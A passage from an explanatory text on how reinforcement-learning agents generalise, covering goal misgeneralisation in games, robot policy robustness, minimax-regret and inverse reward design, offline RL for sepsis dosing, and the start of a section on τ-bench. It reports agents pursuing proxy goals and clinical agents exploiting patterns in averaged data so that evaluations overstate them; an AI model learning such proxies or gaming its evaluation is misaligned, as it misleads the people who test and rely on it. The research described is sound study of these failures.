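For that comparison, about 130 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation of it for another 15. Their scores were clearly higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly on Bank Heist and more on Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changed the maze and the agents' scores fell even further.

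The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between people and agents, because the researchers picked variations on which most agents did badly and they expected people to do well. People also played the variation last, so extra practice may explain part of their improvement. The study shows that agents can fail at easier versions that people handle, but not how common such versions are.

Some of the agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected them. The most robust of these agents used decision trees, and its performance fell by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large losses. We'd expect this if the training rewards are the problem, because a list of objects removes irrelevant colours, but in ordinary Pong the opponent's paddle is still as good a guide as the ball.

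### Varying the training environments

Domain randomisation is a direct remedy. The designer varies the training environment at random so that the agent cannot depend on one fixed version. OpenAI's robot hand made the method well known. In 2018 the company trained a policy in simulation to turn a block in a robot's fingers, varying properties such as friction, mass and lighting, and then ran the policy on a real hand. A later version solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019. Its training started from a single simulation and widened the range of each property as the policy improved. The real hand solved the hardest scrambles only about 20% of the time.

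Many newer robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They learn largely from recorded demonstrations. Several score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced 10,030 variations of these tasks, made by changing seven things. The three existing models below succeeded in 94% to 98% of the unchanged tasks. The last column shows results for a version of OpenVLA-OFT that the researchers trained further on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations.

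| What changes | UniVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 1.8% | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 46.2% | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 69.6% | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | 69.0% | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 81.0% | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Image noise | 21.2% | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% |
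| Objects added or moved | 31.9% | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| All variations | 42.9% | 53.6% | 67.9% | 79.5% |

Varied training almost solved the camera problem but did little for the arm's starting pose. Combined changes are a further difficulty. When Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with two changes at once, it did worse than the separate effects would predict. If each of the seven factors had only five settings, one task would have 5⁷ = 78,125 versions.

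The fairly good results for reworded instructions are misleading. When the researchers deleted the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the soup. If the scene alone identifies the task in training, a policy can ignore the instruction without doing any worse, just as the CoinRun agent could ignore the coin.

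Robot policies improved considerably over the following year. *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes a model, pre-trained on video, whose robot training covered only the standard LIBERO tasks. It succeeded in 86.7% of the variations overall but only 58.1% of those with changed camera positions, which rose to 95.4% after varied demonstrations were added. *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% overall and 96.2% with changed starting poses, but only 60.9% with changed cameras and 58.4% with changed layouts. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scored 96.75% on the standard tasks and 80.03% on the variations, and had the most trouble with starting poses.

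Training methods that discourage reliance on chance correlations also help with only some kinds of change. The method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) made policies much less sensitive to visual changes, but language and the robot's starting pose remained weak points.

A broader test from November 2026 shows how much measured performance depends on which changes are included. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) subjected seven policies to 22 disturbances, including delayed commands and faulty readings of the arm's position. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. A distracting addition to the instruction left OpenVLA-OFT with 0.4% of its normal success rate, while several other policies kept more than 60% of theirs. More varied training may not recover all of this loss, because a robot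 with a blocked camera or an ambiguous instruction may lack information it needs.

### Choosing levels by regret

With domain randomisation, someone has to decide what to vary and how often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to have a program search for the revealing levels. It uses regret, the difference between the best possible result in a level and the agent's result there:

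G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is a level, π is the agent's policy and π′ ranges over all policies. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, so ordinary training, which is designed to achieve a high average, may produce this policy. But if the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse doesn't find it, the regret in that maze is 1. Minimax-regret training is designed to minimize the largest regret over all levels, which rules out the corner policy.

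Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalised this in two theorems. Suppose all results lie between 0 and 1, and training to maximise the average result gets within ε of the best possible average. Let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour. If α is no larger than ε, some policy meets this training standard while pursuing the wrong goal in every level. It loses at most 1 in each level where the goals call for different behaviour and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. This proves only that goal misgeneralisation is possible.

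The other theorem proves that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, the policy loses at most ε on average, however common the revealing levels become after training. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so that minimum is zero.

Training for the highest worst-case reward would not give the same protection. If nobody can reach the cheese in some mazes, every policy scores zero there, so all policies have the same worst-case reward. Regret in those mazes is also zero, so the search selects mazes where the agent could do better.

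In practice, the training program estimates the agent's regret in many levels and keeps returning to those with the highest estimates. The researchers tried this in three maze games and compared it with domain randomisation at fixed values of α. In the game with cheese in the corner, domain randomisation needed revealing levels to make up about 10% of training, while all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The strongest method also made small edits to its stored levels and received the exact best score for each level. It remained robust in all three games even when only one generated level in 100,000 was revealing.

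In practice, a training program rarely knows the best possible score in a level, so the researchers instead used the best score the agent had achieved there so far. This worked badly in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests. In training, chests outnumbered keys, so collecting every key was a good habit. In the revealing levels, keys outnumbered chests, and the mouse rarely got a high score by chance. Its estimated regret in those levels was therefore small, and the level-editing method did worse than domain randomisation.

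The guarantee also covers only levels that the program can produce. If the generator always puts the cheese in the corner and the edits cannot move it, the search will never find a level that reveals the problem. The reward has to be correct in the unusual levels too. For CoinRun, someone would still have to write a generator that can move the coin, although they wouldn't need to know that the coin's position was the problem.

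### Treating the reward as evidence

The CoinRun reward was correct, but a designer may also write a reward that works in training and omits something that matters elsewhere. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that must reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. Its designer expects no lava, so the reward doesn't penalize it. A robot that optimizes this reward as written may drive through lava to save time.

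Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and only in the environment for which the designer wrote it. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote for features such as dirt and grass, w∗ the weights the designer really has in mind, and M̃ the training environment. The method assumes that

P(w̃ | w∗, M̃) ∝ exp(β w∗ · φ̃).

The symbol φ̃ stands for the average features of the paths that the robot takes in M̃ when it follows w̃, for example how many grass squares it crosses. The formula makes a written reward more likely if the resulting behaviour in training is good by the designer's real standard. A larger β assumes a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w∗:

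P(w∗ | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(β w∗ · φ̃) P(w∗) / Z(w∗)

P(w∗) is the robot's prior belief, and Z(w∗) adds up the first expression over all the rewards that the designer could have written.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever the designer writes. Both exp(β w∗ · φ̃) and Z(w∗) are therefore the same whether the lava weight is −10, 0 or 10. The robot learns a good deal about dirt and grass from the evidence, but its belief about lava does not change.

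The robot still has to choose a route without knowing which weight is right. Suppose those three weights are equally likely, each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and a shortcut across two lava squares saves six steps. The average lava weight is zero, so a robot that plans with the average takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible weights. The shortcut then loses 20 for the lava and saves only 6 in steps, so the robot goes round.

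On test maps with 5% lava, the robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. The method worked even when nobody had defined a lava feature and the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square. It worked less well when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The method makes the robot cautious, so it also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold. The true reward must be among the possibilities the robot considers, and the calculation involves solving many planning problems, which is slow in a large environment.

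Asking the designer is less wasteful than avoiding everything new. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the system proposes new environments while the designer is still working on the reward, and uses each revised reward to update its beliefs. Proposing a map with lava would reveal the omission before the robot encounters lava.

Armstrong and colleagues put a similar question to a person about CoinRun. Their system looked at 50 test levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate goals, taking the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent took the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%, but still missed it in more than a quarter of them. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, without asking anyone, took the coin in 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues' method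 is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to reproduce.

A language model can sometimes guess the answer instead. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that learns a reward from demonstrations in which a person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person wanted to keep liquids away from electronics. Their system asks a language model to infer the purpose of the demonstrations, then match each new object to a training object that serves the same role. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or similar names. The method lets a robot use unfamiliar objects that inverse reward design would have it avoid, but if the language model guesses the purpose wrongly, the robot applies its old reward where it doesn't fit.

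### The big world hypothesis

All these remedies prepare an agent before deployment. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argued that for many problems this can never be enough, a view they call the big world hypothesis. The world is many orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot perceive its full state or store the right action for every situation. It has to rely on approximations, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is and what is happening now. An agent that keeps learning can therefore do better than a fixed agent of the same size. Javed and Sutton argue that faster computers will not remove the problem, because better sensors bring in more data and the world itself comes to include other, more complex agents.

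For example, suppose Rob's first door is unlocked for 100 trips, then the second for 100, and so on, and Rob can store only one rule at a time. He succeeds on half the trips if he never changes the rule, and on 99 out of 100 if he changes it after each failure.

However, Rob could get the same result without any further learning if his fixed program remembered which door worked last. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about an agent that lands in one of several domains without knowing which. Suppose two domains require different actions in the same state, and every good policy is likely to pass through that state. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both domains must then have different memories in each when it reaches that state. If every good policy is certain to reach the state, a wrong action there loses 1 unit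 of reward, and discounting is negligible, this applies to any agent that loses less than 0.5 in each domain.

The theorem supports Javed and Sutton in one respect, because something inside the agent has to change after deployment. But a change in memory is enough, so the trained weights can stay fixed. Their supporters can reply that memory is limited too, and that an agent has to learn how to use it somewhere. For example, a fixed policy trained on two doors may be unable to act on the information that both are locked and a window is open.

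Training can cover what matters even when the world is large. The CoinRun agents needed coins in only the last fifth of the level to learn a rule that worked everywhere. A training set has to cover the distinctions that call for different actions, and there may be far fewer of these than there are states. But designers often discover such a distinction only when an agent fails.

Continued learning works only if the agent gets feedback and can recover from its mistakes. An agent that kept learning in the CoinRun test levels would probably improve, since it would earn the reward by taking the coin by accident in more than half of them. A robot that could learn about lava only by driving into it would be destroyed on the first attempt. Continued learning also makes earlier tests less informative, because the policy that passed them is no longer the one in use.

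## Sepsis treatment: a state space built from hospital records

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Besides giving antibiotics, intensive care doctors support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The right doses differ from patient to patient, and too much fluid can damage the organs. Guidelines give only general advice, so practice varies widely.

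Nobody can write down how a particular patient will respond to a litre of fluid, as the designers of VerticalCAS could for the movement of aircraft. An agent also can't learn by trying out doses on patients, as it could by playing the unlimited new levels that CoinRun generates. Researchers instead use offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from records of past decisions. They usually test the agent on such records too, so a mistake in how they describe patients can affect both the agent and its test.

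### Building the AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented the best-known of these agents. They turned hospital records into a Markov decision process through a series of choices:

| Part of the problem | Choice |
|---|---|
| Patients | 17,083 adult admissions with sepsis to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital, from a database called MIMIC-III |
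| Time | up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, in steps of 4 hours |
| Variables | 48, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment received |
| States | 750 clusters of similar records, plus death and discharge |
| Actions | 5 levels of fluid × 5 levels of vasopressor = 25 |
| Transition model | how often each transition occurred in the records, leaving out any seen fewer than five times |
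| Reward | +100 if the patient survives for 90 days, −100 if the patient dies, with γ = 0.99 |

Within each four-hour step, the researchers averaged readings such as heart rate and added up quantities such as urine output. The fluid dose is the total for the step, and the vasopressor dose is the highest rate reached.

The researchers found the clusters with a method called k-means. It starts with 750 points, assigns each four-hour record to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. Some grouping of this kind is unavoidable, because even if each of the 48 variables had only two values, there would be 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion.

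With 750 states and 25 actions, there are 18,750 state-action pairs. The researchers built each model from 80% of the admissions, which contain roughly 200,000 four-hour steps, or about ten per pair. They avoided using more than 1,000 clusters because many would have contained very few records. They acknowledge that their MDP is an approximation and that a POMDP would describe the problem better, because the records show only part of a patient's condition.

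### An estimated value of 84.5

Komorowski and colleagues tested the resulting policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units in the United States. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and that of the AI Clinician's at 84.5. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid than the doctors gave. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients who received doses close to the recommended ones.

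Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the system learned from 100,000 patients. The agent learned from 13,666 admissions, and the larger figure is right only if it includes the admissions used for testing.

No doctor had deliberately followed the new policy, so the researchers estimated its value by weighted importance sampling. This method gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the agent would have. The weight of a patient's record is

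w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the doctors' policy estimated from the records, and the product runs over all the patient's steps. The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' discounted rewards.

Suppose a record has two steps, and doctors gave the recorded doses in 50% of cases in the first state and 25% in the second. If the agent would always have given the same doses, the weight is 1 / (0.5 × 0.25) = 8. If it would have given different doses at either step, the weight is zero. To avoid discarding so many records, the researchers tested a version that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. The weight is then about 7.8 if the doses match at both steps and about 0.003 if they match only at the first.

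If a fraction m of patients die, the value without discounting is 100 − 200m, so a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%. Discounting makes the implied rate lower, because in a full 72-hour record the reward for survival arrives at the eighteenth step and is worth only 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 84. In the test database, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. The estimate therefore suggests that better doses of two treatments would at least halve the number of deaths. Yet Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments had all failed to reduce mortality.

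Testing on patients from other hospitals is a strength of the study. But the researchers assigned those patients to the same 750 clusters and used the same four-hour steps, so the test could not reveal the effect of anything those clusters and steps leave out.

### Changing the clusters

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined such choices one at a time. Three of the AI Clinician's designers co-wrote it. The study used a similar set of 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, with the same four-hour steps and 25 actions.

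The researchers grouped the records into 100 clusters and trained an agent. They then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting points of the clustering. On average, the new agents chose the same treatment as the first one 26% of the time. When the researchers used 200 clusters instead of 100, agreement with the first agent fell to 14%. Choosing at random among 25 treatments would give 4% agreement.

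The agents disagree because a patient's recommended dose depends on which other patients share the cluster. One run of k-means may group a patient with people recovering from surgery, and another may group the same patient with people whose kidneys are starting to fail. Both groupings can look reasonable on the 47 variables Gottesman and colleagues used. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because agents count as disagreeing even when they recommend neighbouring doses.

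The AI Clinician has 750 clusters, so these percentages do not apply to it directly. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models, each from a different clustering, and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value. This is a cautious way to pick a model, but a doctor would still want to know whether the other 499 would have recommended a different dose for the same patient.

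Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended the state description with a simulation in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics. They used their transition model to simulate 2.5 million patients treated the way doctors had treated the real ones. The model predicted that 22.47% would die, compared with 22.5% in the records, and it predicted the average length of the records almost exactly. These results show that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' policy, but it could still be wrong about what would happen under the agent's policy, which is different.

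### An agent that could only intubate

Gottesman and colleagues also trained an agent that decided only when to intubate, or put a tube into a patient's windpipe so a machine can take over breathing. Having so few actions makes the problem easier to solve, but the agent recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the action space, the overuse disappeared.

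The AI Clinician can choose fluids and vasopressors but not antibiotics, ventilation or surgery to remove the source of an infection. Komorowski and colleagues explain that including every treatment would have required a much larger dataset. The omitted treatments still affect the transition model, because its probabilities reflect whatever else the Boston doctors were doing. In a hospital that starts antibiotics later, the same state and the same dose of fluid could lead to different results.

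The dose levels also merge different treatments. The highest level of fluid covers everything above about 530 millilitres in four hours, so 600 millilitres and three litres are the same action. Giving the fluid in the first 15 minutes and giving it gradually over the four hours also count as the same action.

### Confounding: when doctors can see a variable that the agent can't

Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often. If the state omits how sick they are, an agent may wrongly attribute the deaths to the treatment. This problem is called confounding by severity, because severity is a confounder, a variable that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. When the state omits a confounder, the agent learns from a misleading comparison.

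In an example with invented numbers, the state description puts 200 patients in a single state, although half are milder cases and half are severe. Doctors can see the difference and give a drug mainly to the severe cases.

| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder cases | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Severe cases | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| All patients | 100 | 41 (41%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

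The drug lowers the death rate in both groups. But the agent has only the bottom row, where treated patients die twice as often, so it learns to withhold the drug and predicts that 20% of patients will die. If it withholds the drug from everyone, 10% of the milder cases and 60% of the severe cases will die, or 35% overall, compared with 30.5% under the doctors.

Importance sampling produces the same error. The doctors withheld the drug from half the patients in this state, so each untreated patient gets a weight of 2 and each treated patient a weight of 0. The estimated death rate is therefore 20%, the rate among the untreated patients. According to this test, the new policy cuts the death rate from 30.5% to 20%, when it would raise it to 35%. Adding more records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

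This error is worse than the one Rob made with the two doors. Rob's model also lacked a variable, but it correctly predicted how often each door would open. Here the model's predictions are wrong because the doctors used the missing variable to decide whom to treat.

The AI Clinician's 48 variables include many measures of severity, so its error is probably smaller than in this example. But a doctor at the bedside may notice things that nobody records. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can establish that the records contain every confounder, so researchers have to ask clinicians what is missing. The clustering can also lose information about a recorded variable by putting patients with different values into the same state.

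To deal with one confounder, Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose vasopressors had stopped by the end of the record and who died within the next 24 hours. When doctors decide that further treatment is futile, they stop the vasopressors and the patient dies soon afterwards. Those doctors are no longer trying to maximise survival, so including their decisions would have distorted what the agent learned.

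The state can also contain too much. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that some laboratory results in the agent's data would not have reached the doctors in time for the decision. An agent that relies on such results would not have them in time in a real hospital.

### Too few records of untreated patients

Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their agents tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, those with the highest scores on a standard scale of organ failure, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained almost no equally sick patients who went untreated, so the agents could not learn from the data that withholding treatment would be worse.

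An agent that looks for the best action is especially likely to be misled by small samples. Suppose 40% of the patients in some state die whatever doctors do, and the records include ten unusual treatments with five patients each. Each treatment has a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance that all five of its patients survive. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is about 55%, and in that case the agent would choose that treatment.

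This is why the AI Clinician ignores transitions seen fewer than five times. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues say that the agent suggests only treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, almost a third, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. An average state contains about 260 records, so 5% is about 13, which is not many for estimating a patient's chance of survival.

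### The few patients who count

In the evaluation, the score of an agent that differs from the doctors is based on very few patients. If a doctor has a 60% chance of agreeing with the agent at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that they agree at all 13 steps of an average record is about 1 in 770.

Gottesman and colleagues measured this for their own 750-state agent. Of 3,855 patients in the test set, only 25 on average had received every treatment the agent recommended. These patients were not typical, since their records averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. The AI Clinician's 1% allowance for other actions gives every patient some weight, but almost none to those whose treatment differed from the recommendations several times.

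One method that Gottesman and colleagues tried gave its highest rating to a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. The only patients who matched that policy were those whose doctors had seen no need for either treatment, and few of them died. Other researchers raised the same concern about the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the agent recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave, so a bias towards untreated patients cannot explain its high score. This is a good answer to the charge that the agent had learned to withhold treatment, but the patients who matched its advice could still have been unusual in some other way.

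The other evidence for the AI Clinician was that patients did best when their actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own agent, for a policy that chose doses at random, and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the graphs of this pattern were indistinguishable across the three policies. The sickest patients receive much larger doses than others, so any policy that usually recommends small doses will differ most from the doctors' choices for the patients most likely to die.

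Researchers can avoid importance sampling by calculating a policy's value directly from the transition model, but this was no more reliable in Gottesman and colleagues' data. The model-based estimates of the agent's value were so high that they implied no deaths and much shorter stays in intensive care.

### Steps of one, two, four and eight hours

A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours, and the average over that period may still look normal. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is "quite coarse" and call it an initial compromise between the available data and the ability to follow sudden changes. Most later studies of sepsis kept the four-hour interval.

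In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays. They scaled the fluid levels to the step length. They replaced clusters with a neural network that summarises the patient's history so far.

Their learning method restricts an agent to treatments that doctors were reasonably likely to choose, so it needs an estimate of the doctors' behaviour. The researchers produced this estimate in two ways. One version was fixed in advance, based on what doctors did for the most similar patients. The other came from a neural network trained together with the agent.

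They also tested each agent on data with other step sizes. To test a four-hour agent on one-hour data, they repeated each of its choices for four steps. The table shows the results on one-hour data. The value is roughly the estimated percentage of patients who survive, and doctors scored 94.1. The effective number of patients measures how many of the about 2,750 records in the test set really contribute to the estimate.

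| Agent's time step | Fixed estimate: value | Effective patients | Trained network: value | Effective patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 95.7 | 160 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 93.8 | 68 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 90.6 | 30 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 96.4 | 16 |

The ranking depends on the learning setup. The eight-hour agent has the lowest value with the fixed estimate and the highest with the trained network. The highest score in each column is also based on the fewest patients. Sun and Tang weigh value against reliability across all their tests and conclude that steps of one or two hours with the fixed estimate work best overall.

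The differences are small, however. On four-hour data, the fixed-estimate agents with steps of one, two and four hours all scored about 94.9. That test could hardly have favoured the agents with shorter steps, because four-hour data do not show what happened to the patient within each four-hour period. The researchers had to assume that an agent would repeat its first choice for the rest of the period.

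Shorter steps also make evaluation harder because they give the agent more chances to disagree with the doctor. An 80-hour record has 20 four-hour steps but 80 one-hour steps. In the validation data, the largest effective number of patients for any agent was about 80 with one-hour steps and more than 350 with eight-hour steps.

### Insulin doses that seem to come before their cause

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) studies time steps in a different treatment, insulin. A nurse or doctor measures a patient's blood glucose and adjusts the insulin in response, so the original record usually shows the order of cause and effect clearly.

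Dividing the record into fixed intervals can reverse that order. Suppose a nurse finds high glucose at 13:10 and increases the insulin at 13:24. With four-hour intervals, both events fall between 12:00 and 16:00. A state built from that same interval could include readings taken after the dose and affected by it, so researchers are advised to use the previous interval, from 8:00 to 12:00. But if glucose was normal during that earlier interval, the dose appears to be a response to normal glucose, and the high reading appears to be a result of the dose.

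To measure how often this happens, Frost and colleagues used the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They looked for high readings followed by an increase in insulin and low readings followed by a decrease. More than 70% of these pairs fell within a single interval, which reversed their apparent order. The share was already high with one-hour intervals and grew with longer ones, as expected from the median delay of 14 minutes between a high reading and the response. Two events 14 minutes apart have about a 77% chance of falling in the same hour and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour interval.

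Researchers cannot measure this harm from records alone, because nobody knows what would have happened to the patients under another policy. They therefore used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal tests. To stand in for a doctor, they trained an agent to treat the virtual patients competently but imperfectly, at intervals that varied at random from 10 minutes to 2 hours. Its decisions became the training data. They prepared four versions of the data: one with the original timing, one that treated every 10 minutes as a separate decision, and two averaged over intervals of 2 and 4 hours.

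They trained three kinds of agent on each version, one that imitates the doctor and two that try to improve on the doctor's decisions, then tested them on new virtual patients. With the original timing, the two that tried to improve clearly beat the simulated doctor. With four-hour intervals, all three did worse than the doctor, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original data.

The usual evaluation did not reveal this. When Frost and colleagues estimated the agents' performance from the averaged data, the predicted returns were 1.5 to 3 times better than what the agents achieved with the virtual patients. The agents had learned to exploit patterns that existed only in the averaged data, and the evaluation relied on the same patterns. With the original timing, the predictions were reasonably accurate.

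The size of the effect may not carry over to sepsis. The simulated doctor made a new decision at least every two hours, so every four-hour interval merged several decisions, and their timing did not depend on the patient's condition. Real doctors may leave a stable patient's doses alone for hours and act within minutes when the patient gets worse. Sun and Tang's results do not resolve this uncertainty, because they come from records that the researchers had also divided into fixed intervals.

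Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original timing and using a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary. The agent's estimate of an action's value then becomes

r + γ^Δt V(s′),

where Δt is the time until the next decision and r is the discounted reward collected in the meantime. If the basic unit is 10 minutes, a dose that stays in place for an hour has a Δt of 6. Of the 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare that the researchers reviewed, 43 had converted their data to regular intervals, and only one explicitly modelled irregular ones.

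### From records to patients

Only 3 of the same 50 studies, published between 2016 and 2026, tested their agent in a prospective human trial, which follows patients from the start of the study onwards. Two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on past records. The three trials listed by Frost and colleagues concerned type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery, so none concerned sepsis.

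In 2019, the AI Clinician's designers, Komorowski and colleagues, described it as "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and called for prospective tests. The registry entry for Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes two later studies. In the first, off-duty doctors reviewed the system's advice on batches of patient data, so it could not affect anyone's care. The second, which the registry lists as not yet enrolling, is to run the system in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units, with an estimated 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. It is meant to test whether such use is feasible, in preparation for a large randomised trial that would measure whether patients do better.

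One randomised trial has tested a different kind of AI tool for sepsis, which checks whether doctors follow a treatment protocol and does not choose doses. Clinical Trials Arena reports that, among the trial's 301 patients, compliance was 82.9% with the tool and 70.1% without it. The tool had no significant effect on admissions to intensive care or on deaths within 30 days.

New dosing studies still rely on records. The 2025 OVISS study used reinforcement learning to decide when patients should start vasopressin, a second vasopressor. No randomised trial has identified the best time to start, as CHEST Physician's article *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* notes, although its headline presents the result as an effect of the drug. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang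 and colleagues, August 2026) applied the approach to steroids, with 24-hour time steps and a test on a second set of past records.

The closest thing to a clinical test of dosing advice is an experiment with doctors and written cases, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). The system it studied compares a patient with similar past patients and recommends the fluid and vasopressor treatment with the lowest predicted mortality for the next four hours. Its advice scored significantly better than the doctors' decisions when evaluated by importance sampling on the records of 6,928 patients. But this advantage disappeared in the cases where doctors would most want advice, which were patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and patients for whom the reasonable treatments varied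 widely.

The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six such difficult cases each. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without the system and 56.3% of the time when they saw its single recommendation, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did much better with the recommendation than if they had always followed it, which would have been optimal in only 31.8% of decisions. When the advice was poor, they often moved to a neighbouring dose, and those choices were far more likely to be optimal than choices further away. A few said the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

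## Customer-service agents: a domain made of a database, tools and a written policy

Unlike the sepsis researchers, the designers of an airline's customer-service agent do not have to build states out of raw records, because the booking system already has a structure. The agent reads and changes the database through software functions called tools. The designers still have to tell the agent which changes it may make, usually in a policy document, written in ordinary English, that a language model reads before it talks to the customer.

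Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, released a test of them called τ-bench in June 2024. The τ (tau) is short for "tool-agent-user". The test began with two domains, an airline and an online shop. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a third, technical support for mobile phones.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's database | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 4 customers, 9 lines, 5 plans |
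| Agent's tools that change data | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent's tools that only read | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Customer's tools | none | none | 30 |
| Tasks | 50 | 115 | 114 |

### What the state contains and what the tools allow

A state in the airline domain consists of the database, the customer's situation and the conversation so far. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. One customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, and will cancel and rebook if a change is impossible. The agent has to find this out by asking, so the problem is a POMDP. If each of the 2,000 reservations could only be active or cancelled, the database alone would have 2²⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁶⁰², far more than the number of legal Go positions.

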